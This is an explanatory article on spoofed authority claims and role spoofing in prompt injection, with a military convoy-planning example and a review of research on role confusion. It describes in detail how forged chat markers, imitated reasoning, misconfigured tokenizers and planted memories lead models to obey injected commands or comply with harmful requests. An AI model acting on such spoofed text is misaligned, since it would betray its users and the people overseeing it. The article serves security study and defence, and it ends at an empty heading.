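# Spoofed authority claims against language models, compared with military authentication of orders

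## What is a spoofed authority claim?

A spoofed authority claim is text that falsely presents its author as someone whose instructions a language model should follow. The supposed author might be a system administrator, the company that built the application, the user or a military commander. Developers train current models to prioritize some sources of instructions over others, so a model may follow a request it would otherwise ignore if it attributes the request to a higher-priority source.

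Fraudsters were spoofing email addresses and caller IDs before language models existed. A mail server can check a sender's address against a record that the sender's organization publishes elsewhere, but a language model receives the claim, and nearly everything it could use to judge the claim, as one body of text. The damage depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that accepts a false claim writes something it should have withheld. An agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it change files, send messages or direct equipment, may carry out the false order.

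### Messages and roles

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Developers train the model to hold a conversation by using inputs laid out as a list of messages, each labeled with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines five roles. "System" marks messages that OpenAI adds. "Developer" marks instructions from whoever built the application, "user" marks the end user's input, and "assistant" marks the model's earlier output. "Tool" marks text returned by a program such as a search engine or a database.

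Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the latest email. The model produces a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding software to fetch the email. The software fetches it, adds it to the conversation's list of messages under the role "tool", and runs the model again on the longer list. The model's input now contains the text of the email, which anyone could have written, alongside the developer's rules and the user's question.

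The application sets the role label, not the model, so someone who writes a malicious email cannot change its label from "tool" to "user". But the label records only the channel a message came through, which does not reliably identify the sender. OpenAI describes the user role as covering end users' input and also as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to supply, and notes that in applications built on its interface the model cannot determine whether a separate end user exists. Messages from a colleague at an unlocked terminal, or from a thief with a stolen password, get the same label as messages from the rightful user.

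*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how software converts the list of messages into a single stream of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, before it reaches the model. The conversion follows fixed formatting rules called a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends. Ordinary content can never contain these special tokens, because if an attacker types something that looks like one, the software turns it into ordinary text tokens. The true boundaries can therefore always be recovered in principle, but typed imitations often work on models anyway because of how models learn to keep track of roles.

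### The instruction hierarchy

Labels alone do not tell a model what to do when two messages conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024), an OpenAI paper from April 2024, argued that most known attacks on language models stemmed from this gap. It compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with unrestricted access to the machine. In its opening example, an email assistant reads a message containing an order to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, and does so. This is prompt injection, an attack in which a model obeys text that it should treat as data or as low-priority input.

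The proposed remedy was a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. System messages, which at that time came from the application's developer, had the highest privilege, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs. The ranking applied only to conflicts. A lower-level instruction that fits the higher-level ones counts as aligned, and the model should follow it. For example, a car-sales bot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction, such as a customer's order to sell a car for one dollar, or refuse if it cannot otherwise continue.

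To teach this, Wallace and colleagues generated two kinds of training data. For aligned instructions, they split a compound request (such as a twenty-line poem in Spanish) into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-level text. They treated every instruction found while browsing or using a tool as misaligned. GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on this data resisted attacks better than a similarly tuned model without it, by up to 63% on the main tests and up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. Describing the ranking in the system message worked much less well. The fine-tuned model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers expected the models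 to remain vulnerable to strong adversaries.

OpenAI has since divided the top of the ranking. The 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* has the following order.

| Level | Where its instructions come from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The *Model Spec* only | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the *Model Spec* or system messages | Root |
| Developer | The builder of the application, and some defaults in the *Model Spec* | Root, system |
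| User | The end user, and some defaults in the *Model Spec* | Root, system, developer |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the *Model Spec* | Any level above, even by implication |
| No authority | Model outputs, tool outputs, quoted text, files, images | Does not apply: the content counts as information |

OpenAI's Model Spec revision of October 29, 2026, presented in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, regrouped the guidance around five values. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the document still the only source of root instructions. The revision made manipulation by third parties a separate item in the list of risks. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also repeated its earlier caveat that the document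 describes behavior the company is working toward and that its models do not yet fully reflect it.

Other companies publish similar rankings. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) summarized several vendors' documents and placed tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, messages from other agents and automatically stored memories in the lowest tier, which has no authority. They drew from OpenAI's *Model Spec* the rule that text from a lower channel must not by default override a higher instruction, however authoritative the text sounds.

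The words "by default" matter because OpenAI lets a higher level delegate authority to a lower one, even implicitly. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the instruction file in the project folder, although the file arrives as tool output. The model then has to work out how far the delegation extends, and an attacker can try to make an order look as if it were covered. The blanket rule of 2024 was safer in this respect, but it would have made the coding assistant much less useful.

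### Why a ranking rewards impersonation

An attacker gains little by impersonating someone if the model gives all text equal weight, but can gain much more if the model ranks instructions by their source. Let *p* be the probability that a model follows an instruction it attributes to its user, and *q* the probability that it follows the same instruction when it attributes it to a tool output. An attacker who controls a tool output and successfully passes as the user raises the chance of success from *q* to *p*, a gain of *p* − *q*. Suppose, for example, that *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.90 before a model is trained to rank sources, so the gain is 0.05. If training lowers *q* to 0.05 and leaves *p* unchanged, the gain rises to 0.90.

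The training works in that unsigned orders now nearly always fail, but an attacker can still lie about who sent an order. Edelman and colleagues draw the same distinction between attacks that try to make a model forget or ignore the hierarchy and attacks that exploit it. They call the second kind role spoofing, which means making text look or sound as if it came through a more privileged role than it did. Better obedience to the ranking doesn't prevent this, because the model already applies the ranking correctly and is wrong only about the message's source.

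At one level, root, a false claim of authority gains nothing, because root instructions come only from the *Model Spec* and no message can change them while the model is running. OpenAI gives the example of a system message announcing a special safety-testing mode in which all policies lapse. The model should refuse whether or not the message is genuine. The drawback is that the rightful authorities cannot unlock the action either. This is tolerable for a short list of prohibitions but unworkable for everyday decisions that somebody must be able to change.

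### Three forms of the false claim

In the simplest form, the writer claims in plain prose to be the administrator, the user's boss or an officer at headquarters, and gives that as the reason to comply. This requires no technical knowledge.

A second form imitates a privileged message instead of describing its author. The attacker may copy the format, using fake role labels, fake boundary markers or invented turns of conversation. The attacker may also copy only the style, without mentioning rank. People tend to write to assistants in short, direct requests, while programs tend to return structured data, and Edelman and colleagues found that models use such differences as evidence of who is speaking.

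The third form is a forged record, left in a document or in the notes that an agent keeps between sessions. The record may contain no order, only a claim that an order, a permission or a change of policy already exists. The agent finds it later, when it can no longer see how the record got there. Vendors' documents give stored memories the lowest rank, but memories still influence behavior. According to Newsroom America, the 2026 *Model Spec* has a new subsection on how memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. A false memory could therefore influence an agent even if it doesn't count as an instruction.

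PIAtlas, a taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, classifies the prose claim precisely. It sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text, not by the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. Each of its six classes covers one part of the text that an attacker can change without changing the underlying request. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from thirteen published benchmarks and a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant and could adapt to its defenses. One of the researchers checked 300 of the labels by hand and agreed closely with the model.

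| Class | What the attacker changes | Share in benchmarks | Share in competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, through format | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to inspection | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role in which the model judges the request | 14% | 4% |
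| Output coercion | The form of the response | 8% | 12% |

PIAtlas lists claims of authority in prose as the first technique under social engineering, alongside emotional appeals, urgency and threats, and false pretexts. It classes the same claims as structural spoofing when they are made through tags, tokens or fake tool output. Imitation of style is harder to classify, but without counterfeit structure or a stated reason, it seems to fall under plain instruction manipulation. Forged records have no separate class because PIAtlas treats memory and documents as places through which any of the six constructions can be delivered.

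The shares add up to more than 100% because most attacks combine classes. For example, one template in AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for agents, is written as if by the user and wrapped in a tag that presents it as a notice to the model. Both kinds of spoofing rose in the competition, which suggests that people turn to false identity when plain orders stop working. But this is a single competition, and social engineering includes much besides claims of rank. The shares also count what attackers wrote, so they are weak evidence of what succeeded. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second competition achieved their aim.

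### Authentication, authorization and integrity

Three security terms help locate the weakness. Suppose a clerk receives an email, apparently from the company's director, ordering a payment to a supplier.

Authentication establishes that a message comes from the sender it names and that nobody has altered it. The clerk authenticates the order by calling the director on a known number and reading the order back. The property of being unaltered is called integrity. If the director sent the order but an intruder changed the supplier's account number on the way, the sender is real but the message's integrity has failed. Authorization is the decision whether an authenticated sender may have a particular action carried out. A genuine order for $50,000 is unauthorized if the director may approve only $10,000.

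The instruction hierarchy is a set of rules for authorization. It determines whose instructions prevail, assuming the model already knows who is speaking. Role labels provide part of that information, since they identify the channel, but they don't identify the people behind it or show what happened to a text before it entered. A prose claim of authority encourages the model to fill this gap from the text itself. PIAtlas lists "verifying authority outside the prompt" among the defenses against social engineering, which means not relying on the text to establish who is speaking.

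### A fuel convoy

An imaginary agent plans fuel convoys for a brigade, an army formation of a few thousand soldiers. The brigade's battalions use the fuel, and the brigade reports to a division, which commands several brigades. The agent's developer message contains instructions to match requests to available trucks, choose routes from an approved list and issue movement orders through a tool. Its user, the brigade's transport officer, asks for tomorrow's plan. The agent calls another tool to fetch the supply requests, and one battalion's request for diesel contains an extra line under "remarks". The line is an order to send the convoy on a new route, purportedly from division operations, the staff section that directs the division's current activity.

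The agent's input contains the text of that line, the label "tool", the tool's name, the rest of the request, and the instructions from the developer and the transport officer. The agent can make further tool calls to find out whether the new road exists, whether it will bear a loaded tanker and whether other requests mention it. Its input does not show who typed the line, whether it was there when the battalion submitted the request, or whether anyone in division operations has heard of it.

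These words could have ended up in the remarks field in several ways. A division officer may have used the wrong form in a hurry. A battalion clerk may have noted down a real telephone call, or copied an order that expired last week. An intruder may have edited the request. If the rest of the input is the same, the model computes the same response probabilities in each case. It can estimate which explanation is generally more likely, but it cannot tell which is true this time. An intruder could also format the line like a message from the transport officer, or plant a note in the agent's memory saying that division made this road the standard route a month ago.

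Under the ranking, the line is tool output and has no authority. But the rest of the request is also tool output, including the quantity of diesel and the hour of delivery, and the transport officer plainly wants the agent to act on those. The agent has to judge whether that delegation extends to the route. OpenAI advises that the model ask when an instruction might be intended but could do serious harm. Without an answer, the agent might obey a false order and send fuel trucks down a road the enemy chose, or ignore a real one and send them down a road that division has just closed because of mines.

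## How could a false order reach a military language-model agent?

The convoy agent is hypothetical, but armed forces already use language models on a large scale, and staff in the United States have built many of their own agents.

### Military use so far

On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an internal platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial language models. It began with a version of Google's Gemini. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the department added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026, for sensitive but unclassified work.

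In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of about 3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The exact number of users is uncertain, since Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed a higher figure to a senior official that same week. Harper also reported Mazol's plan to put leading models on the department's secret and top-secret networks.

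Staff can also build agents with a Google tool that Kelly (2026) announced in *Gemini for Government* on March 10. Six weeks later, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) put the total at 100,000. By June the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, counted hundreds of thousands. Many were probably experiments, since CDO Magazine (2026) reported about 870,000 agent sessions by late May, which is fewer than nine per agent even if nobody built another one after April. The agents' work includes drafting after-action reports, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. A false order to such an agent would produce a bad report, which could mislead whoever relies on it.

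Planning and intelligence work is closer to the convoy example. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people use Maven, an AI-enabled system for managing the battlefield. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes its spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every Marine Corps command now has access. Maven includes other kinds of AI, so its users may not all work with language-model agents. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, Freestone's paper for the Australian Army's research center, describes how soldiers in Ukraine have typed questions into a phone app from the software company Palantir and received battlefield information selected by a language model.

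### Where outside text comes in

GenAI.mil accepts typed messages and uploaded files, retrieves passages from users' documents, searches the web and keeps past conversations. CDO Magazine reported 6.9 million uploaded documents by May. A planning or intelligence agent might also read email, radio transcripts and the output of other agents. The protections in the table are common in computer and radio security. How much they help a particular agent depends on the software around it.

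| Channel | Who can put text into it | Usual protection | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Anyone with an account, or at an unlocked terminal | Login with a smart card or password | The login identifies an account, not a superior whom the user claims to quote |
| Email | Anyone who can reach the mailbox | Digital signatures, checks on the sending server, filters | A forwarded order no longer carries its author's signature in a form the agent can check |
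| Shared documents | Everyone with permission to edit, and the authors of anything they paste in | Folder permissions, version history | Permission to edit a file is not permission to give orders |
| Captured documents and web pages | The enemy, or anyone at all | Rules for handling untrusted material | The agent has to read hostile text to do its job |
| Transcribed radio | Anyone with a suitable radio and, on a protected network, its key | Encryption, call signs, authentication procedures | The transcript may contain the words without the result of any check |
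| Stored memory | The agent, and indirectly the author of anything it has read | Access controls on the database | The controls cannot tell a true note from a planted one |
| Other agents | Anyone who can influence what those agents read | Passwords or keys for each program | The key identifies the agent, not the source of the order it passes on |

Many of these checks take place before the text reaches the model, and their results can be lost on the way. A mail program that verifies a signature displays a mark beside the message. If the software passes only the body of the email to an agent, the agent cannot tell a signed order from an unsigned one. More can be lost over radio. A human operator knows which network an order came over, may recognize the voice and can demand authentication. Transcription software passes on only the words unless its designers also made it record the circumstances.

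Relaying a false order makes its origin even harder to trace. Suppose a battalion clerk pastes a paragraph from a forged email into a shared plan. One agent summarizes the plan, and the convoy agent reads the summary. The clerk and both agents were authorized to use their systems, so no access check fails. The convoy agent receives the false order from a trusted program, without the forger ever needing an account. Freestone cites research on "prompt infection", in which a malicious instruction copies itself from agent to agent like a computer virus.

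An agent that rejects anything irregular could also reject genuine messages. On the day GenAI.mil launched, for example, a pop-up with a recruiting-poster slogan and a link appeared on Pentagon computers. At least one senior Army official and that official's office wondered whether hackers had put it there, according to DefenseScoop reporting that Quiroz-Gutierrez summarized. The staff needed evidence from outside the pop-up, a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and videos on social media, to confirm that it was real.

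### Freestone's case against natural language

Freestone attributes the problem to natural language, which people evolved for dealing with both allies and rivals, so it serves deception as well as cooperation. It also relies heavily on unstated context. Programming languages avoid both problems, because each expression has one meaning and the programmer must spell out everything the machine needs.

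Military communication falls in between. Armies use fixed vocabularies and standard formats for orders, and the receiver repeats each message back to the sender, a practice called readback. They adopted these practices because vague orders can be disastrous, and Freestone gives the charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War as an example. But even military language depends on shared training and unstated assumptions, and no standard language yet serves communication among people, from people to machines and among machines.

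Language models are open to false orders because they receive both instructions and data as text. Freestone compares a malicious prompt to a false command that an adversary introduces into a radio network. A convincing message can deceive a human listener too, but in Freestone's view agents lack people's natural defenses against deception. People also have some reason to trust one another because they know that a liar risks punishment and disgrace. An army cannot court-martial an agent, so Freestone concludes that agents cannot hold a place in the rank structure.

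The paper assumes that attackers will compromise these systems at some point, and it tries to limit what they could then do. Its main recommendations to the Australian Army are to:

- keep language models and agents to low-stakes work such as summaries, translation and office tasks;
- bar agents from issuing orders or connecting directly to command-and-control systems, except in simulations and controlled tests;
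- limit what each agent can see and do according to the user's rank or clearance;
- require a person to approve any output that could lead to outside action;
- forbid agents to communicate with one another;
- use structured prompts where practical, and have the agent restate its task for the user to confirm, which soldiers call a back brief.

The last of these deals mainly with misunderstanding and would do little against a forger. "Send convoy 4 by route 7 at 0500" is clear, but it may still be false. A forger can fill in a structured form correctly, and if the agent sends its back brief to whoever gave the order, the forger will confirm it. Freestone accepts that attacks can succeed even when the format is restricted. The limits on permissions and the human approval are more useful because they restrict the damage even when the agent accepts a false order. However, they require the Army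 to give up most of the speed and independence that make agents attractive in combat.

### Nichols's case for commanding agents

Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, argued in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, published in the defense magazine War on the Rocks, that the Pentagon should treat agents as subordinates instead of tools. His model is mission command, in which a commander sets out an operation's purpose and limits, known as the commander's intent, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Subordinates should be able to carry on when they cannot reach the commander.

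He has been trying this since 2023 and now runs dozens of agents from his basement, which look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it within his stated intent. He acknowledges that this is a hobby, that nobody audits it and that a mistake costs him only money. It shows that agents can pursue a loosely stated goal without constant supervision, but it is not evidence of how they behave when a capable enemy is sending them orders.

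Nichols also wants units to run models on hardware they control, because an enemy could cut or corrupt the link to a distant data center. His proposed pilot program would give about half a dozen officers each a ten-person agentic unit for a year. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. Technical staff would test the models before use, and the commander would be responsible for everything the agents did.

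Freestone and Nichols agree that nobody can punish an agent. Freestone therefore wants to keep agents out of the chain of command, while Nichols wants to put each one under a human who takes all the blame. They differ more on reliability, and Freestone's doubts about it are now dated. Nichols notes that in 2023 models had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert four minutes, and that they have since reached the same odds on tasks that take more than sixteen hours. But a more capable agent still needs to know whose orders it is carrying out. Nichols relies on testing, limits on tools, kill switches and records, and proposes no procedure for an agent to check who issued an order.

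### Why mission command makes forgery easier

An unusual order stands out in a unit that issues detailed orders in a fixed format. Under mission command, commanders write orders for the situation and expect subordinates to fill in the gaps, so orders vary more and an unusual one is weaker evidence of forgery.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 orders, of which 100 are forged, and half of the forgeries look unusual. If 1% of the 9,900 genuine orders also look unusual in the strict unit, the agent sees 99 unusual genuine orders and 50 unusual forgeries, so about a third of the unusual orders are false. If 20% of genuine orders look unusual under mission command, the agent sees 1,980 of them alongside the same 50 forgeries, so only about 2.5% of the unusual orders are false. An agent that rejected every unusual order would reject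 about two genuine orders for each forgery in the strict unit and about forty under mission command, where its commander would soon tell it to stop.

Knowing the commander's intent gives the agent some protection. If the brigade wants its battalion fueled by dawn with no trucks lost, an order to abandon the fuel at a crossroads makes no sense, and an agent that understands the purpose can question it, while one that only carries out instructions might not. But a competent forger would write an order that fits the purpose, such as a detour around a bridge said to be damaged. The forger could also claim that division has changed the purpose, as higher headquarters sometimes do.

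The risk is greater when an agent is cut off from headquarters, because it cannot ask the commander whether an order is real. It may still be reading local radio traffic, captured papers and messages from nearby agents, any of which could carry a false order. An enemy who can jam the link to headquarters can time a false order to arrive when it is hardest to check.

### The chain of command in US policy

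On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI in national security (DefenseScoop, 2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and required a review every year after that. One aim of the update is for AI systems to "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a properly designated succession of individuals who exercise authority for a lawful purpose. Under that definition, an agent is not a link in the chain, regardless of what Nichols's units might call it.

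The memorandum does not explain how an AI system should verify that an order came from one of those individuals. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. An agent could meet that definition and still obey a forged order until somebody noticed. The memorandum also forbids arrangements that would let a company or an adversary disable a system, or materially modify it without the government's approval. A forger does not need to do either, because the agent is working as its builders intended and has only misidentified the sender. More specific rules could come from the classified annex, the policy on AI in national security systems and the baseline security practices that the memorandum ordered.

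The revised directive was due around September 3. Just Security, a forum on national security law, described the update as still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. Without a public text, it is unclear whether the revision will cover authenticating orders to AI systems. Even if it does, it might not apply to the convoy agent. Nichols notes that the current directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, and an agent that assigns fuel trucks is not a weapon.

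The Pentagon is building a new headquarters for its drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027.

### Has it happened?

There is no well-known public case of a forged order deceiving an agent that an armed force had deployed. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because armed forces have good reasons to keep such a case secret and might not recognize one. An agent's log can look the same whether the order it obeyed was forged or genuine.

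Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter about the directive that a foreign adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents, so that other countries would restrict American forces' access to bases or airspace. He did not report an attack.

Researchers have shown that injected text can make language models act against their users' wishes, including in the email competition that Damianakis and Psounis analyzed. Pentagon staff have built many agents on a platform that reads uploaded files and web pages, according to Pentagon figures. Two further claims are inferences, namely that an enemy could get text in front of one of these agents and that the agent would have the power to do serious harm. The first seems likely for agents that read captured documents or the open web, but the second depends on permissions that armed forces rarely publish.

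In civilian tests, models have received false information from a source they had reason to trust, although nobody forged anything. Nichols reports that three of Anthropic's evaluations caused real-world incidents because a configuration error gave the models internet access when their prompts said they had none.

Nichols proposes that each pilot unit preserve its model versions, mission orders, agent taskings and human interventions. Those records would help investigators reconstruct what an agent did after a suspicious order. To find out who sent the order, they would also need a record of the channel it came through and any checks made along the way.

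## Why can a model not tell reliably who is speaking?

The convoy agent's input records exactly which channel the line about the new route came through, but not who wrote it. Current models often misidentify even the channel, because ordinary training does not force them to rely on that record.

### From messages to tokens

Four steps turn a list of messages into a prediction.

1. The chat template writes the messages out as one continuous text, with the name of the role directly after the marker that starts each message.
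2. A program called the tokenizer cuts this text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The special tokens that serve as markers have numbers of their own.
3. The model looks up a vector for each number, which is a long list of values that it acquired in training.
4. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions. The last layer gives probabilities for the next token.

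After the second step, the developer's rules, the transport officer's question and the battalion's fuel request are all parts of one long sequence of numbers. The line about the new route might take up forty of its several thousand tokens.

A properly configured tokenizer splits any typed copy of a marker into ordinary tokens. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same twelve characters of one marker in the Qwen3 models can become either one special token or six ordinary ones. The logs show identical text in both cases.

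This difference makes a simple rule possible: the role of any piece of text is the one named right after the most recent genuine start marker. Edelman and colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needs only two layers to apply this rule to the message it is answering. In the first layer, each token takes in information about what came just before it, so a role name that directly follows a genuine marker becomes different from the same word elsewhere. In the second layer, the network finds the latest such role name. For conversations up to any chosen length, it identifies the role correctly whatever an attacker writes inside a message.

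The proof assumes that no attacker can get a genuine marker into a message. Whether that holds depends on the tokenizer's settings. The usual safeguard breaks up a typed copy of a marker only if the model's configuration file declares that marker special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In 33 of the 67 distinct configurations, covering 255 of the 400 models, the file omits markers that surround tool output, so a typed copy of one of these still becomes the real token.

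Zhan and colleagues also kept the text of an attack fixed and changed only how the tokenizer encoded the forged markers. Encoding them as ordinary text lowered the attack's success by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the drop was only 8 points, because the model still treated the forged text as a real turn. Correct tokenization therefore helps considerably, but it cannot guarantee that a model will ignore forged markers.

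### Why training need not teach the rule

Training adjusts a model to produce better continuations but doesn't check how the model identifies the speaker. The model can therefore learn any method that finds the right role in the training conversations. Style usually indicates the role, and so does position, since the developer's rules tend to come first.

Wording is a very reliable cue to the sender in ordinary conversation. Suppose that each word of a message is, on average, 1.2 times as likely to appear in a user's message as in a tool output. One word is weak evidence, but if the words count independently, thirty of them give odds of about 240 to 1 that the message came from a user. A model could identify nearly every sender this way without looking at the role markers. The method fails when somebody chooses the words to mislead.

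Edelman and colleagues showed that their two-layer network can follow any of three rules, depending on its settings. All three work on ordinary conversations, but two fail when an attacker copies another role's style, types fake markers, or does both.

| How the network finds the role | Ordinary conversation | Borrowed style | Imitation markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
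| From the last marker, real or imitation | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| From the last real marker | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The entries for the content rule hold with high probability, provided the message contains enough telling words. The other entries always hold.

One setting in the network controls how much an imitation marker counts. If a conversation contains no imitations, changing this setting does not affect what the network computes. Training on ordinary conversations therefore does not favor the safe value over the unsafe one. Developers can supply the missing evidence by training on forged conversations, and Edelman and colleagues accept that this may stop the particular forgeries they studied. They did not prove that large models end up with one of the bad rules, and only experiments can show whether they do.

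### Probing for roles inside a model

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for an answer in models' activations, the values a model computes at each position as it processes text. They trained role probes, simple classifiers that use a token's activations to estimate the probability that it belongs to each role.

Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text and wrapped each one in the labels of five roles: system, user, tool, the model's answer and the model's reasoning, which many current models write out under a separate label before they answer. The five versions of a passage had the same words at matching positions, so a probe could tell them apart only by the label's effect on the activations. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could have learned what users sound like instead of how the model represents the label "user".

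The researchers then applied the probes, which had been trained only on labels, to a gpt-oss-20b conversation about growing tomatoes. OpenAI made this model, and anyone can download its weights. With the correct labels in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed every label and 85% when they labeled the whole conversation as a user's message. In the last case, the probability of "user" was only 2%, so the probe was responding to style.

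The researchers repeated the test on four models with users' messages from 200 real conversations, first under the correct label and then under the label "tool". The mislabelled messages resemble an attack in which a web page or email contains text that reads like a user's request.

| Model | Probability of "user", labeled user | Probability of "user", labeled tool | Probability of "tool", labeled tool |
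|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the models had followed the correct rule, the middle column would be near zero and the last one near 100%. The label lowered the probability of "user" in every model, but style had a much larger effect. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

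Position was the misleading cue for system messages. The researchers removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly labeled system message a hundred tokens in. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave that message about a 5% probability of being system text, but gave unlabeled text at the start a probability close to 100%. This test covered one model, and developers train models on system messages in different ways.

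### How style and claims of identity affect obedience

A probe reading matters for security only if the model's behavior changes with it. Ye and colleagues first tested this with an attack that imitates the model's own reasoning, which models are trained to act on. The forged text gave an invented reason why a forbidden request was allowed. Six OpenAI models, including three versions of GPT-5, complied with 0% to 4% of 313 harmful requests without the forged text and about 60% on average with it.

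The researchers then had another language model reword each forgery, keeping the argument but dropping the phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Persuasiveness seems to have mattered little, because forgeries with absurd reasons, such as the color of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones, so the drop probably didn't happen because rewording weakened the arguments. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing one characteristic two-word phrase lowered the success rate by 19 points.

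The probes assigned the original forgeries an average probability of 79% of being the model's reasoning, higher than the 68% for its genuine reasoning. The average for the reworded forgeries was 29%. Across 626 attempts, the attack succeeded 9% of the time for the group with the lowest probabilities and 90% for the group with the highest.

Their second experiment is closer to a false claim of authority. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to send out a confidential file. The researchers put the same command in 212 different wrappers. Some stated that the text came from the user or from a tool, some imitated the message formats of other models, and some did not indicate a source. The probe measured only the command, not the wrapper.

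In 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time where the probe gave it the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% where that probability was highest. Wrappers that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the 5% with the highest probability. The probe also predicted success among wrappers that claimed the same role. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of success multiplied by about 1.8 when the probability of "user" rose by 10 percentage points. Simply stating who is speaking can therefore change how a model represents the words that follow, although this result comes from one fairly small model.

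Style cannot be the whole explanation. When Ye and colleagues tried ordinary injected commands, without forged reasoning, five of the six models obeyed at most 2% of them, even though the commands read like a user's. The researchers argue that these models had memorized what common attacks look like, which is a different skill from knowing where a text came from. This fits the results, since adding forged reasoning to the same commands raised the attacks' success rate to between 56% and 70%. But the results also show that a model can refuse a command that its activations represent partly as the user's.

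Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, quoted the researchers' conclusion that role labels were "a formatting trick that became the security architecture" of language models. One reader of the post compared the labels to in-band signaling, in which control signals travel in the same channel as the content. Telephone networks once used this method, and callers could get free calls by reproducing the right tones. The comparison is imperfect because users cannot reproduce the special tokens that mark roles if the tokenizer works properly, but it fits the models themselves better, since they respond to text that imitates those labels.

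### Content cues and structure cues

Ye and colleagues emphasize style, but Edelman and colleagues found that models also rely on structure, meaning anything that looks like a boundary or a role name. To compare style and structure, Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation, quoted a few words that appeared in it only once, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They then compared the probabilities the models gave to "yes" and "no" with the true answer.

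In one version, the researchers made the content misleading by packing several consecutive messages from a real conversation into a single message without any markers, then asked about a passage in the middle. A model that went by content would attribute the passage to its original sender. In the other version, they made the structure misleading by surrounding the passage in question with imitation markers. Every message in this version contained random web text, which gave no clue to its sender.

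Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never wrong when the content was misleading but failed when the structure was fake. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had more trouble with misleading content. Qwen3.5-27B got every misleading case wrong in both versions. The differences between models are less certain than they look, because the results changed with the wording of the question. A model may also use different cues when it is carrying out a task than when someone asks it about a quotation. But hardly any of the models seemed to follow the correct rule consistently, and an attacker who forges both content and structure does not need to know which cue a model relies on.

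### Forged users in AgentDojo

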